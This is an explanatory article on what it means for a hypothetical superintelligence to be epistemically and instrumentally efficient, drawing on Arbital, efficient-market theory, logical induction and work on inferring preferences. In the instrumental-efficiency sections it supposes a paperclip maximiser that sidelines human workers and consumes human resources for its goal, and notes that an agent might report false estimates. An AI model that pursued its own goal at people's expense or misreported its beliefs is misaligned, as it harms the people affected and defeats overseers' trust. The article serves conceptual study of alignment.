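# Efficiency and optimality of superintelligent agents across tasks

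## Superintelligence, tasks and the meanings of "efficient"

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, from mathematics to planning to persuasion. Anyone who could predict its every move would have to be about as capable as the system itself. Researchers can instead leave open what it would do and assume only that it would not make mistakes people can foresee. This assumption implies that a superintelligence would be efficient at all tasks, meaning that no person or group could tell in advance which way its estimates are wrong, or think of a strategy that serves its goals better than the one it chose.

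The phrase "efficient at all tasks" comes from the discussion under Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. Arbital is an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Its article *Advanced agent properties* likewise lists efficiency relative to humans in every domain as one thing general superintelligence would bring.

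Efficiency is a weaker requirement than perfection but a stronger one than being better than humans on average. An efficient system can make any number of mistakes, as long as nobody can foresee how it will be wrong. A system that won nearly every contest would still not be efficient if it had a flaw that a bright child could point out.

### Tasks, domains and errors

A task is one problem with a standard of success, such as winning a particular game of chess or pricing a particular house. A domain is a class of such problems. Arbital's *Real-world domain* adds that each domain has its own characteristic options, such as placing stones on a board in Go, or steering, accelerating and braking in driving.

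The system that does the task is an agent. It follows a policy, a rule that maps what it has seen so far to what it does next. Its environment is whatever responds to its actions with observations and rewards. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) divide the environment into two parts. The dynamics determine how the state changes and what the agent perceives of it, and the reward function assigns a number to each change of state and action. So two environments with the same dynamics can have different tasks if their reward functions differ.

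To compare policies when the outcome is uncertain, theorists use expected utility. They take each possible outcome $o$, give it a value $U(o)$ by the agent's own preferences, and weight that value by the outcome's probability under the policy $\pi$:

$$E[U \mid \pi] = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

Suppose a driver can take two routes to the station. The motorway takes 20 minutes four times out of five and 60 minutes the fifth time, an average of 28. The back road always takes 30. A driver who only wants to spend less time in the car on average should take the motorway, but one whose train leaves in 35 minutes should take the back road, because it always gets her there in time, while the motorway does so with probability 0.8. The drivers differ only in what counts as success, so nobody can call either choice a mistake without knowing which driver made it. If the first driver gets stuck in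 a traffic jam, she still chose well given what she knew, including the risk of a jam.

Estimates need a similar distinction between error in general and predictable bias, which is an average error in a known direction. Suppose a valuer's figures for houses are £20,000 too high on average, and vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of about £10,000. In thousands of pounds, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, $20^2 + 10^2 = 500$. Anyone who has noticed the bias can subtract £20,000 from each new valuation and reduce the average squared error to 100. The remaining error may still cost somebody money, but no one can tell before the sale whether the next valuation is too high or too low.

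Share prices are the standard example of error without predictable bias. In an article on efficient markets for the online economics library Econlib, Jones and Netter explain that if investors' expectations are unbiased, a price should move only when those expectations change, and it should move up or down at random. Prices in such a market can turn out badly wrong, but traders cannot know in advance whether the correction will be up or down.

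"Known" has to mean known to somebody, so every claim of efficiency needs a comparison group, meaning the people relative to whom the agent is or is not efficient, along with their tools, information and available time. If the claim leaves out their information, it becomes absurd, because someone who has just hidden a coin under the left-hand cup can predict the error of any agent that guesses the right-hand one, however clever the agent is.

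### Grades of performance, and tic-tac-toe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, sorts a machine's performance within a domain into five grades:

- **Subhuman:** worse than most people.
- **Par-human:** about as good as most people, ahead in some places and behind in others.
- **Weakly superhuman:** ahead of most people always, and ahead of everyone most of the time.
- **Strongly superhuman:** ahead of everyone by a wide margin.
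- **Optimal:** impossible to improve on.

Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in each domain. The definition includes optimal performance because strongly superhuman performance is impossible at some tasks. Tic-tac-toe, for example, is a draw if both players avoid mistakes, and most adults can learn to avoid them in an afternoon. After that, no system can beat them, however intelligent it is. A definition that required strongly superhuman performance in every domain would therefore make superintelligence impossible.

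A task's headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. It is zero for tic-tac-toe and enormous for arithmetic speed, where a computer can be billions of times faster than a person. Nobody knows the headroom for most interesting tasks, and experts can misjudge it. *Relative ability*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes a remark about Go made after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the leading masters. According to the remark, the masters had thought they were one or two stones (the usual unit of handicap) short of perfect play, but now thought they were about three or four short.

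Even in a game this small, the optimal move depends on the task. Several opening moves are equally good if the task is never to lose, but not if it is to win as often as possible against a beginner. After a corner opening, only one of the opponent's eight replies holds the draw, while after a centre opening four of them do. A player who always opens in the centre can therefore be optimal at avoiding losses but is probably not optimal at winning against a beginner who replies more or less at random.

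All of this assumes that players can only make legal moves. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky calls a game "logical" when a thought experiment treats its rules as unbreakable laws of physics and the board and two players as the entire universe. In a real game of tic-tac-toe, a player can also distract her opponent, bribe him, or alter a mark while he looks away. These extra options make it a different task, since a domain is defined partly by the options available. Optimal play guarantees at least a draw in the logical game but very little in the real one, where a person who considers only the board may have no idea that she is about to lose.

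A physically messy domain can still be limited if the agent has few kinds of action. Arbital describes a robot driver that has to deal with deer on the road and burst tyres in real time, and counts this as a realistic but limited domain because the robot responds only by steering and changing speed. If the robot instead started a hedge fund and used the profits to hire a chauffeur, its options would be so wide that the only domain large enough to hold them would be the real world. According to the entry *Rich domain*, a domain this open has too many strategies, too irregularly arranged, for people to search through all the best ones, and its known rules do not make it easy to set a firm limit on what a player could achieve.

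Widening the domain from the board to the room makes part of the claim about superintelligence impossible to check. Anyone can check that a player is optimal on the board by working through the possible games, but nobody knows what optimal would be in the room, so an observer can no longer check for optimality, the second half of Yudkowsky's "or". It still makes sense in both domains to ask whether people can find a better strategy than the agent's. This test is harder for the agent to pass in the room, because people can suggest bribes as well as moves.

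### Three definitions of superintelligence

The strength of the claim also depends on what a superintelligence is supposed to surpass. The oldest well-known definition comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with each individual person, up to the cleverest, and covers every intellectual activity. Read strictly, it includes tic-tac-toe, where no machine can far surpass a careful child, though Good presumably did not have such cases in mind.

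The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in the notes of the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, describes a mind that goes far beyond "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows for exceptions such as the trivial games. "Humans" could mean typical people, the best person in each field or everybody working together. Another of Bostrom's definitions requires a mind to outperform "the best current human minds" across many very general domains. Wilks (2019) quotes this version in a critical lecture at Gresham College in London and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks also explains that the definition has to mention many domains because machines have long outperformed people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

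Genewein and his co-authors set a far higher bar in their DeepMind report, first published in June 2026 and since revised. They compare a superintelligence with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a whole specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform such a group on virtually all tasks of human interest, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The standard is the best that people could hypothetically achieve, alone or in a group of whatever size suits the problem, so if one brilliant person would do better than the large group, the system is compared with that person.

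The comparison uses 2010 technology because people perform better with better tools, so a bar set by human performance would otherwise keep moving. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task. According to the report, ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough for that. The report compares the system with crowds because a single superintelligence might run as millions of copies at once, and a bar this high avoids the question of whether those copies count as one mind or many. The report also mentions, but does not adopt, an alternative definition under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding people to it no longer helps.

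Whether a machine counts as efficient depends heavily on the group it is compared with. A machine could meet Good's definition by outdoing every living mathematician individually, and still choose lines of research that ten thousand mathematicians, given a decade, could improve on. It would be efficient relative to each mathematician but not to the group. DeepMind's bar closes much more of that gap, but leaves another, because people with the AI tools of 2026 may notice errors that no team with 2010 technology would have found.

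None of the three definitions implies that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task, either. Each sets a level of performance, and an agent could reach a high level and still make a few mistakes that outsiders can foresee. Two of the definitions are also worded as "virtually all", whereas the claim is about all tasks, and people might still know better in the exceptions. Anyone who makes the claim therefore needs an argument for it, unless they define superintelligence to include efficiency.

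### Three senses of "efficient"

Engineers usually call a system efficient if it uses few resources. Computer scientists measure those resources in computation, data or steps. Genewein and colleagues use the word this way when they describe algorithmic efficiency, the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They cite estimates that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image-recognition program, has since fallen by a factor of about three every year.

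Economists use the word in several other senses. Tesfatsion's university course notes, *Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, distinguish them by what is not wasted. Productive efficiency means that an economy wastes no physical resources, which is close to the engineer's meaning. Pareto efficiency means that it wastes no utility, so nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Economists mean this when they call an allocation efficient. Informational efficiency, the usual sense in finance, means that prices make the best use of all available information.

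The efficiency of an agent is related to that last notion. An agent is efficient relative to a comparison group if it makes no errors that the group can predict, and Arbital's main analogy is the efficient market. Tesfatsion treats informational efficiency as roughly one of the requirements for Pareto efficiency, because wasted information could have made somebody better off. But this connection applies to a whole economy and does not carry over to a single agent, which can pursue its own goals without any foreseeable mistake and leave everyone else worse off.

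Efficiency in this sense has little to do with how much computation an agent uses. A program that occupies a data centre for a week to value one house is very wasteful, but there may be nobody who can tell whether its estimate is too high or too low. Multiplying the floor area by the average local price takes almost no computation, but any estate agent knows that the result will be too low for a house with a sea view.

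From here on, an agent is "efficient" relative to a comparison group if the group cannot predict the agent's errors. It is epistemically efficient if the group cannot foresee the direction of any bias in the agent's estimates, and instrumentally efficient if the group cannot think of a better strategy than the one the agent chooses.

Board games show how efficiency differs from the two properties people most often confuse with it, always beating humans and playing perfectly. *Relative ability* dates chess programs that always beat human masters to 2006, but dates efficiency only to around 2016, when teams of a human and a program began to lose to programs playing alone, a sign that human advice had stopped helping. The 2016 date is uncertain, and Arbital is more cautious, saying that a person may still sometimes find a better move than a modern program does. In checkers, computer play became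 perfect in 2007.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman on average | The system beats people overall, though they can still catch some of its mistakes | Chess programs around 2006, which beat masters but could still gain from a human partner |
| Efficient | Nobody in the comparison group can foresee an error or suggest an improvement | Chess programs from about 2016, if human advice really had stopped helping |
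| Optimal | No possible player could do better | Checkers programs since 2007 |

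## Epistemic efficiency: estimates whose errors no human can predict

Even a superintelligence would have to estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, and its estimate would be wrong, perhaps by a lot. Yudkowsky uses this example in the Arbital article that defines epistemic efficiency. He thinks people should never expect to know beforehand that the estimate will be, say, 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate by that amount.

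The definition does not depend on that argument. It requires only that nobody in the comparison group can predict a bias in the estimates, whatever the reason. A weather service could have this property relative to its listeners, and a very intelligent machine could lack it.

Let $X$ be the true value of some quantity, $A$ the agent's estimate, and $G$ everything the comparison group knows, including the estimate. The agent is efficient if

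$$E[A - X \mid G] = 0$$

So in cases that look alike to the group, the agent's overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Since the group knows $A$, the condition also means that $E[X \mid G] = A$, so the group has no better estimate than the agent's. The expectation is the actual average over all such cases, which may differ from what the group believes. If it were defined by the group's beliefs, anyone with a firm but mistaken opinion about stars could make an agent inefficient.

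$G$ has to include the estimate because people can detect some biases only after hearing it. Suppose half the houses in a town are worth £280,000 and half £320,000, and an agent exaggerates the difference, valuing them at £260,000 and £340,000. Its average error is zero, so people who have not heard a valuation cannot say which way it will be wrong. But anyone who hears "£340,000" and knows what houses in the town are worth can correct the valuation by subtracting £20,000.

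The condition concerns the average error. If a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying £1 million, an efficient agent values it at £1. Anyone can predict that the ticket will almost certainly pay nothing, which would make this valuation too high. But nobody can improve on the valuation, because the rare win makes up for all the losses.

### What the group knows, and what it can work out

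The more the group knows, the harder the condition is to meet. Suppose an agent assumes that every star contains the same share of hydrogen as a young one. A schoolchild may be unable to improve on its estimates, but an astronomer knows that stars turn hydrogen into helium as they age, so she expects the estimate for an old star to be too high. If she does not know the star's age, she needs an instrument to measure it and time to use it.

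Whether an estimate is efficient depends on people's tools and time, even when nobody learns anything new about the world. Consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. An agent that gives this a probability of 10% is efficient relative to people with only pencil, paper and an afternoon, but not relative to people with a laptop, who can compute the digit. Both groups know the definition of π, which settles the answer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call this kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty. Thinking can remove it, but can't remove uncertainty about a coin toss.

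Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. The formula above therefore assumes that the group has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, which no group of people has done.

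A more realistic version replaces the group's knowledge with the rules it can carry out. A rule $w$ looks at a question and at the agent's estimate, then either picks the question out ($w = 1$) or leaves it ($w = 0$). The agent is efficient if

$$E[\,w \cdot (A - X)\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every rule } w \text{ the group can use}$$

A better computer or another year of work adds rules to the list. The group has to choose its rule before it sees the answers, because afterwards anyone can describe a rule that picks out exactly the overestimates.

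### Accuracy and calibration

An agent that values every house exactly 1% too high is more accurate than any human valuer, but it is not efficient, because people can predict its error. An agent that misses by 20% on average can still be efficient if nobody can tell whether its estimates are too high or too low. Efficiency relative to a group does require a minimum level of accuracy, since no estimate that the group can work out may have a smaller average squared error than the agent's. This minimum is very low if the group knows very little.

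Efficiency is easy to confuse with calibration, but a calibrated agent may not be efficient. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An efficient agent must be calibrated relative to anyone who keeps a record of its forecasts, because that person could otherwise predict its errors by picking out, for example, all the questions where it gave 70%.

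Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 building projects a 70% chance of finishing on time, and 700 of them do. The agent is perfectly calibrated. But people in the trade know that it matters whether the builder has worked with the architect before. Half the projects have such a builder, and 80% of those finish on time, compared with 60% of the rest. The agent's forecasts are ten percentage points too low for the first half and ten too high for the second, and the errors cancel in the total.

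The Brier score measures what the agent loses by this. It is the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores $0.3^2 = 0.09$ when the project finishes on time and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ when it does not.

| Projects | Finished on time | Score at 70% | Score with the feature |
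|---|---|---|---|
| Same architect as before | 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 (forecast of 80%) |
| New architect | 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 (forecast of 60%) |
| All | 70% | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The feature improves the score by 0.01, which is the square of the ten-point error in each half. If the rates had been 90% and 50%, the improvement would have been 0.04. Even an improvement of 0.01 would be valuable to a gambler. If each ticket paid $1 when a project finished on time, and the agent had to buy and sell tickets at its own price of 70 cents, someone who knew about the architects could buy a ticket for every project in the first half and sell one for every project in the second. She would make 10 cents a ticket on average, or $100 in all.

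Forecasters can also improve their calibration without learning anything. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can assign 80% probability to things it is sure of, to raise the success rate of its 80% forecasts. If only seven out of ten such forecasts have come true, adding five certainties brings the record to twelve out of fifteen, or 80%. Anyone who can recognise the certainties can still win by betting on them at the forecaster's odds.

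### The efficient market

Yudkowsky's model for epistemic efficiency is a market in which such bets no longer pay. The economist Eugene Fama set out the theory in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), a survey of the research to that date, where he calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Competition is supposed to bring this about. As Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains, if traders have a sign that a share will be worth more, and the price does not yet reflect it, they buy until it does.

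Fama notes that "fully reflect" is too vague to test, so he restates the idea in terms of expected returns. Let $r_{t+1}$ be the return on a share over the next period, $r^*_t$ the return that investors require for holding it, and $\Phi_t$ the information available now. In an efficient market

$$E[\,r_{t+1} - r^*_t \mid \Phi_t\,] = 0$$

This has the same form as the condition for an agent, with $\Phi_t$ in place of $G$. Economists test the claim against different sets of information. In the weak form, $\Phi_t$ contains only past prices. In the semi-strong form, it also contains public information such as earnings announcements and stock splits. To test the strong form, economists check whether anyone profits from information that others cannot get. In effect, the three forms compare the market with different groups of people, from those who study price charts to company insiders. Fama found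 no important evidence against the first two forms and limited evidence against the third. He called full efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" that he did not expect to be literally true, and used the three forms to find the level of information at which the hypothesis fails.

He also separates this condition from the older theory that prices follow a random walk. In a random walk, every return is an independent draw from the same distribution. Past returns help traders estimate that distribution, but their order does not, so nobody can foresee a month of unusually large moves. Efficiency only rules out a forecastable average. People can likewise know that an efficient agent's errors will be larger for distant stars than for near ones, as long as they do not know which way the errors will go.

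Yudkowsky limits the comparison to short-term prices in heavily traded markets. He thinks anyone who claims to predict 10% monthly moves in the shares of S&P 500 companies is mistaken. He would be at least as sceptical of someone who claims to beat an efficient agent's estimates as an economist would be of an uncle who boasts of his profits on General Motors. Even a long run of profits may prove little. Someone who sells options may earn a small, steady income and seem to have found a flaw in the prices, until one crash wipes out all the gains.

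Every test of market efficiency also tests a model of the return investors require, which is known as the joint hypothesis problem. Suppose a share costs £100 today and will be worth £108 next year on average. Today's price is a predictably low estimate of next year's, but it is correct if investors need an 8% return to make up for the risk, an allowance that Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* also describes. If 5% would have been enough, the share is too cheap. A researcher who observes the 8% return cannot tell these cases apart without a model of what investors require.

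In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz also objected to the theory itself. If prices removed all the profit from trading on information, people who pay for research would get nothing back, so they would stop, and prices would no longer reflect what they had found. They concluded that when information is costly, prices can reflect it only partially. For example, if it costs £10,000 to investigate a company, its shares have to be mispriced by enough, and often enough, for somebody to earn that money back.

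### Where an agent differs from a market

The argument of Grossman and Stiglitz does not carry over directly to a single agent. A market gets its information from outsiders who want to be paid. An agent that has a use for the answer can do its own research, so it does not have to leave errors for other people to profit from. But an agent that wants only a rough valuation of a house may decide that an inspection isn't worth the effort, and neighbours who have been inside may then know about a leaking roof that the agent has missed.

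The joint hypothesis problem is milder for agents too. An estimate of the number of atoms in a star includes no reward for risk, so people can compare it directly with the best later measurement. But they need to know what sort of estimate it is, because an agent that gives the most likely payout of the lottery ticket will correctly answer zero, which is £1 too low on average. Efficiency is a property of the agent's actual estimates, and the agent might have a reason to give a false figure, so people also need to know whether it reports what it believes.

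The analogy is also too strong in another respect. When traders notice that a price is too low, they push it up by buying, whether or not the company's managers agree. If people notice that an agent's forecasts for old stars are too high, they can write an article about it, but the agent will go on making the same error unless it looks for such errors or listens to those who find them. The evidence for market efficiency shows how competition affects prices, so it gives little reason to expect efficiency from an agent with no competitors. Such an agent needs some internal process that corrects its predictable errors.

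### Logical induction: a reasoner with traders inside it

Garrabrant and his colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed a reasoner with such a process. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a separate process slowly publishes proofs. The researchers treat each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

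The traders are computer programs that take the day's number $n$ and the prices so far as input and output what to buy and sell. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps on day $n$ stays below some fixed power of $n$. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks a fixed sum until the proof appears, and from then on makes 50 cents every day. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit its prices.

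This weakens an older standard of rationality, under which nobody should be able to construct a set of bets on which a reasoner is certain to lose money. That standard is too strict, because a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct such bets. Logical induction only requires the reasoner to avoid being exploited by bookmakers with limited time to think.

The authors prove that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion, by describing one:

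1. It lists all the polynomial-time traders, gives them budgets so that none can lose without limit, and merges them into a single firm that admits more of them each day.
2. It then looks for prices at which the firm could gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever the truth turns out to be. Over all the days together, these gains come to less than a dollar.
3. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the firm could as well. Since the firm cannot, no trader can.

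Suitable prices only exist if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence might state that its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is true, so traders should buy, and at 50 cents it is false, so they should sell. If they switch gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which they do neither, but there would be no such price if they switched abruptly.

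Many good properties follow from this one criterion. The price of each statement converges, and the limiting prices are consistent, with every theorem at $1. The reasoner also learns patterns long before it sees the proofs. If a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner comes to expect one of these outputs for new inputs, even when nobody can prove the general rule and each case would take years to run. If no trader can find a pattern in the late digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each possible value of a digit a probability of 10%.

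The result closest to epistemic efficiency is a theorem about bias. Let $P_i$ be the price on day $i$ of the $i$th statement in a sequence, and $T_i$ its true value of 1 or 0. The weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, pick out some of the statements by a rule that a polynomial-time trader could use, and together they add up to infinity. Then if the average error

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,(P_i - T_i)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}$$

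converges as $n$ grows, it converges to zero. This is the second version of the condition for efficiency, with polynomial-time rules as the comparison group. Suppose the reasoner priced every statement in a sequence at 70 cents, although 80% of those in odd places are true and 60% of those in even places. The rule "pick the odd places" would give an average error of −0.1. The theorem rules this out, because a trader could buy the odd ones for ever and make 10 cents each time.

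The average error does not always converge. The paper gives an example in which statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the statements in a block are true or all are false, and nobody can predict which. Giving each statement 50% is sensible, but the average error will be large most of the time because the latest block outweighs all the earlier ones. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. The average error does go to zero if a polynomial-time program can work out how the earlier statements in the selection turned out before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next one.

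In this construction, the choice of comparison group affects the reasoner. If the traders had less time, the same method would produce a reasoner that needs less computation and is less capable. These traders pay nothing for their research, so Grossman and Stiglitz's objection does not apply, and the market does not have to leave them any profit.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. A trader may make a million dollars before its gains level off, and the reasoner's prices may be absurd for any finite number of days, yet the reasoner still counts as a logical inductor. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. "Logical Induction" proves that no program can take any provable statement and any margin, such as one cent, and return a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1. Such a program would let people decide whether any given statement has a proof,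 which is impossible in general. The paper describes its algorithm as not meant for practical use. It shows that a reasoner without lasting, detectable biases is possible, but it gives no assurance about an estimate of one star made on one particular day.

### Hypotheses at least as wide as ours

The firm inside a logical inductor eventually includes every polynomial-time trader. Without any traders that can tell odd from even, the reasoner could have kept charging 70 cents indefinitely. Arbital's definition likewise requires any efficient agent to be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any model used by a person or institution. If the truth is sometimes a hypothesis that people can consider but the agent can't, people will sometimes make better predictions.

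More data does not fix this kind of gap. Suppose an agent forecasts a toy shop's monthly sales and can only represent steady growth or decline. After twenty years of figures, it will have an excellent estimate of the trend but will still forecast too low every December. A shop assistant who remembers only last year could predict that error. The error also persists if the agent can represent a Christmas peak but gives it a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

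The requirement covers only hypotheses that improve predictions, so an agent does not need to be able to represent astrology. It does not need human concepts either, as long as its predictions are just as good. In logical induction, for example, a trader can profit from a difference in price between a statement and its double negation, and so help correct the prices, without representing what the statement means or having any theory of the world.

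One commenter on the Arbital page applies the requirement to the machines in films that fail to understand love or self-sacrifice. If the audience can see that the hero will give up his life for his friends, and the machine cannot, the machine is not epistemically efficient relative to the audience. A single foreseeable mistake is enough to rule out efficiency, even if the machine calculates everything else perfectly.

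Another commenter doubts that such a strict property is very useful. The commenter takes efficiency relative to humans to mean roughly "smarter in every way", and argues that neither the economic value of AI systems nor the difficulty of making them safe changes much when they reach it. A system that lacked the property in a few domains could still matter enormously in the rest. The person replying on the page agrees that people often assume efficiency when a weaker property would support their conclusion. They defend the idea mainly as a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will believe something for a bad reason, even though those people can already see a better inference themselves.

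## Instrumental efficiency: strategies no human can improve on

An agent can have excellent estimates and still choose badly, for instance if it knows what every house in a town is worth and then buys the one nearest the station out of habit. It can also choose well with poor estimates. A buyer who overvalues every house by 10% will still pick the best of three that cost the same. Choices therefore need a condition of their own. Arbital calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to some group of people, if its strategy always achieves at least as much expected utility as the best strategy they can think of. If $\pi_A$ is the agent's strategy and $U$ its utility, then

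$$E[U \mid \pi_A] \ge E[U \mid \pi] \quad \text{for every strategy } \pi \text{ the group can think of}$$

As with estimates, the expectation is the actual average over cases that look alike to the group.

The definition has three qualifiers. First, strategies are judged by the agent's own utility. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If it melts down church bells for wire, people may be appalled, but their objection doesn't show that another strategy would produce more paperclips. Second, the rival strategy must use options the agent actually has. A car's route planner isn't inefficient because a helicopter would be faster. Third, the strategy must stay within the domain, so a program can be efficient at chess without considering whether to unplug its opponent's computer.

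To meet this condition, an agent must be able to consider every useful strategy that people can consider. Suppose a taxi company's program can send messages to passengers but compares only driving routes. A passenger who knows about a footbridge can improve on its plan by walking across and meeting the car on the other side.

Efficient markets are a good model for estimates, but no institution is a comparable model for strategies. A market sets prices but does not directly choose between plans. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market that would design a nuclear reactor so reliably that anyone who claimed beforehand to have a better design would almost certainly be wrong.

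### The paperclip inference

Suppose someone says that a paperclip maximiser would trade with people, because human workers are productive. A listener replies that it could make more paperclips by replacing the workers with machines and using all the material that people now use for other things. If the maximiser is efficient relative to the listener, one of these must be true:

- It will not trade with people.
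- It will trade, because the plan with the machines has a flaw that the listener missed.
- It will trade, because trading produces more paperclips than the listener thought.

Arbital recommends usually just saying that a paperclip maximizer would not trade, because another plan would make more paperclips. There are exceptions, but dwelling on them gives the idea of trading more attention than it deserves.

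The maximiser may replace the workers with machines, or it may do something better still that nobody has thought of. Because it is efficient, the listener can be fairly confident that it will produce at least as many paperclips as her own plan would have, without knowing how it will make them. The inference is therefore much more useful for rejecting predictions than for making them. It also assumes that the agent is efficient, which nobody should assume of an AI system merely because it is clever.

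### The time machine

The inference is hard to stick to if people picture the maximiser as a person they could persuade. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* instead describes a time machine connected to an output channel. For each possible output, the machine looks into the future and counts the paperclips that would result, then produces the output with the highest count. It has no mind or intentions, so nobody would try to persuade it that people make good trading partners, and they would naturally ask which future contains the most paperclips.

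The metaphor greatly overstates what an efficient agent can do. A 4096-bit encryption key is one of about $10^{1233}$ possible strings. The time machine produces the right string immediately because it can detect which one works. A superintelligence with a finite computer might never find the key, but it would still be efficient if people could not find it either. The time machine also never takes a gamble that fails, whereas an efficient driver who chooses the motorway will sometimes get stuck in traffic. Arbital therefore offers the metaphor as a guide to which policies an efficient agent would choose, not to how capable it is.

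The same article compares chess programs from 1985 and 2015. A fairly strong amateur might beat the 1985 program and notice that it moves its queen more often than it needs to. She can't detect any such habit in the 2015 program, and she can explain each of its moves only by saying that it makes a win more likely. If a move surprises her, she should conclude that it is better than she thought, or that the move she preferred is worse than it looks.

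But this applies only to an amateur without a computer. Arbital does not extend it to a grandmaster with hours to think, and the amateur might find a better move with a stronger program.

Route planners do not meet even the amateur's standard. One commenter on the Arbital page concludes that Google Maps is not efficient at driving directions. When it seems to be sending a driver on a stupid route, the commenter thinks there is about a 40% chance that the route really is stupid.

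### Counting apparent blunders

If an agent is efficient, its apparent mistakes should be rare, and an observer can check whether they are. Nothing could count against a claim of efficiency if people explained away every apparent mistake as hidden brilliance.

Suppose someone starts out 95% confident that a program is efficient relative to her. She sometimes misjudges good decisions, so she expects 10% of the program's decisions to look like blunders if it is efficient, and 50% if it is not. Her initial odds are 19 to 1, and by Bayes' theorem each independent apparent blunder divides them by $0.5/0.1 = 5$.

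| Blunders in a row | Odds that it is efficient | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.76 to 1 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.15 to 1 | 13% |

One apparent blunder should barely worry her, but after three independent ones she should think that the program is probably not efficient. Three strange moves that belong to one long plan are closer to a single piece of evidence, because if she has misunderstood the plan, she has misjudged all three.

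She also has to count the decisions that look fine, each of which multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. If the three blunders came from ten decisions, her confidence falls only to about 90%. Someone who collects only a program's worst moves from thousands of games can make almost any program look inefficient.

The result depends most on how often she mistakes a good decision for a bad one. If she did so only 1% of the time, finding a single blunder would reduce her confidence from 95% to about 28%. In chess, she can get closer to that error rate by playing out both moves many times before calling either a blunder. She cannot replay a company's ten-year strategy, and a defender can always say that it will succeed later.

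### A mistake by whose preferences?

So far the observer has known what the program is for. Without that knowledge, she cannot call any decision a mistake, and watching the agent for longer may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a result of this kind. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy:

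$$\pi = p(R)$$

The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the whole policy can predict every action but still cannot work out the reward function $R$ from the policy, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy.

Suppose a man loses a game of chess in ten moves. He may have wanted to win and played badly, wanted to lose and played well, or wanted to make exactly those ten moves and played perfectly. All three explanations fit everything he did, but the third kind of explanation would make any agent, even a brick, count as efficient.

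Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a man's behavior does not help us work out what he wanted. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the explanation. "He wanted to do whatever he did" takes hardly any more space than a description of what he did, so it is among the simplest explanations. Another explanation, about as simple as the sensible one, is that he wants the exact opposite of what he seems to want and always plans as badly as possible. This part of the argument is less formal than the proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and there is no accepted definition of a reasonable one.

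They conclude that observers need additional assumptions about what an agent wants or what kinds of mistake it makes. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Anyone testing for efficiency therefore has to state the agent's preferences before looking at its choices. Otherwise someone defending the agent can explain away every apparent blunder by changing the preferences.

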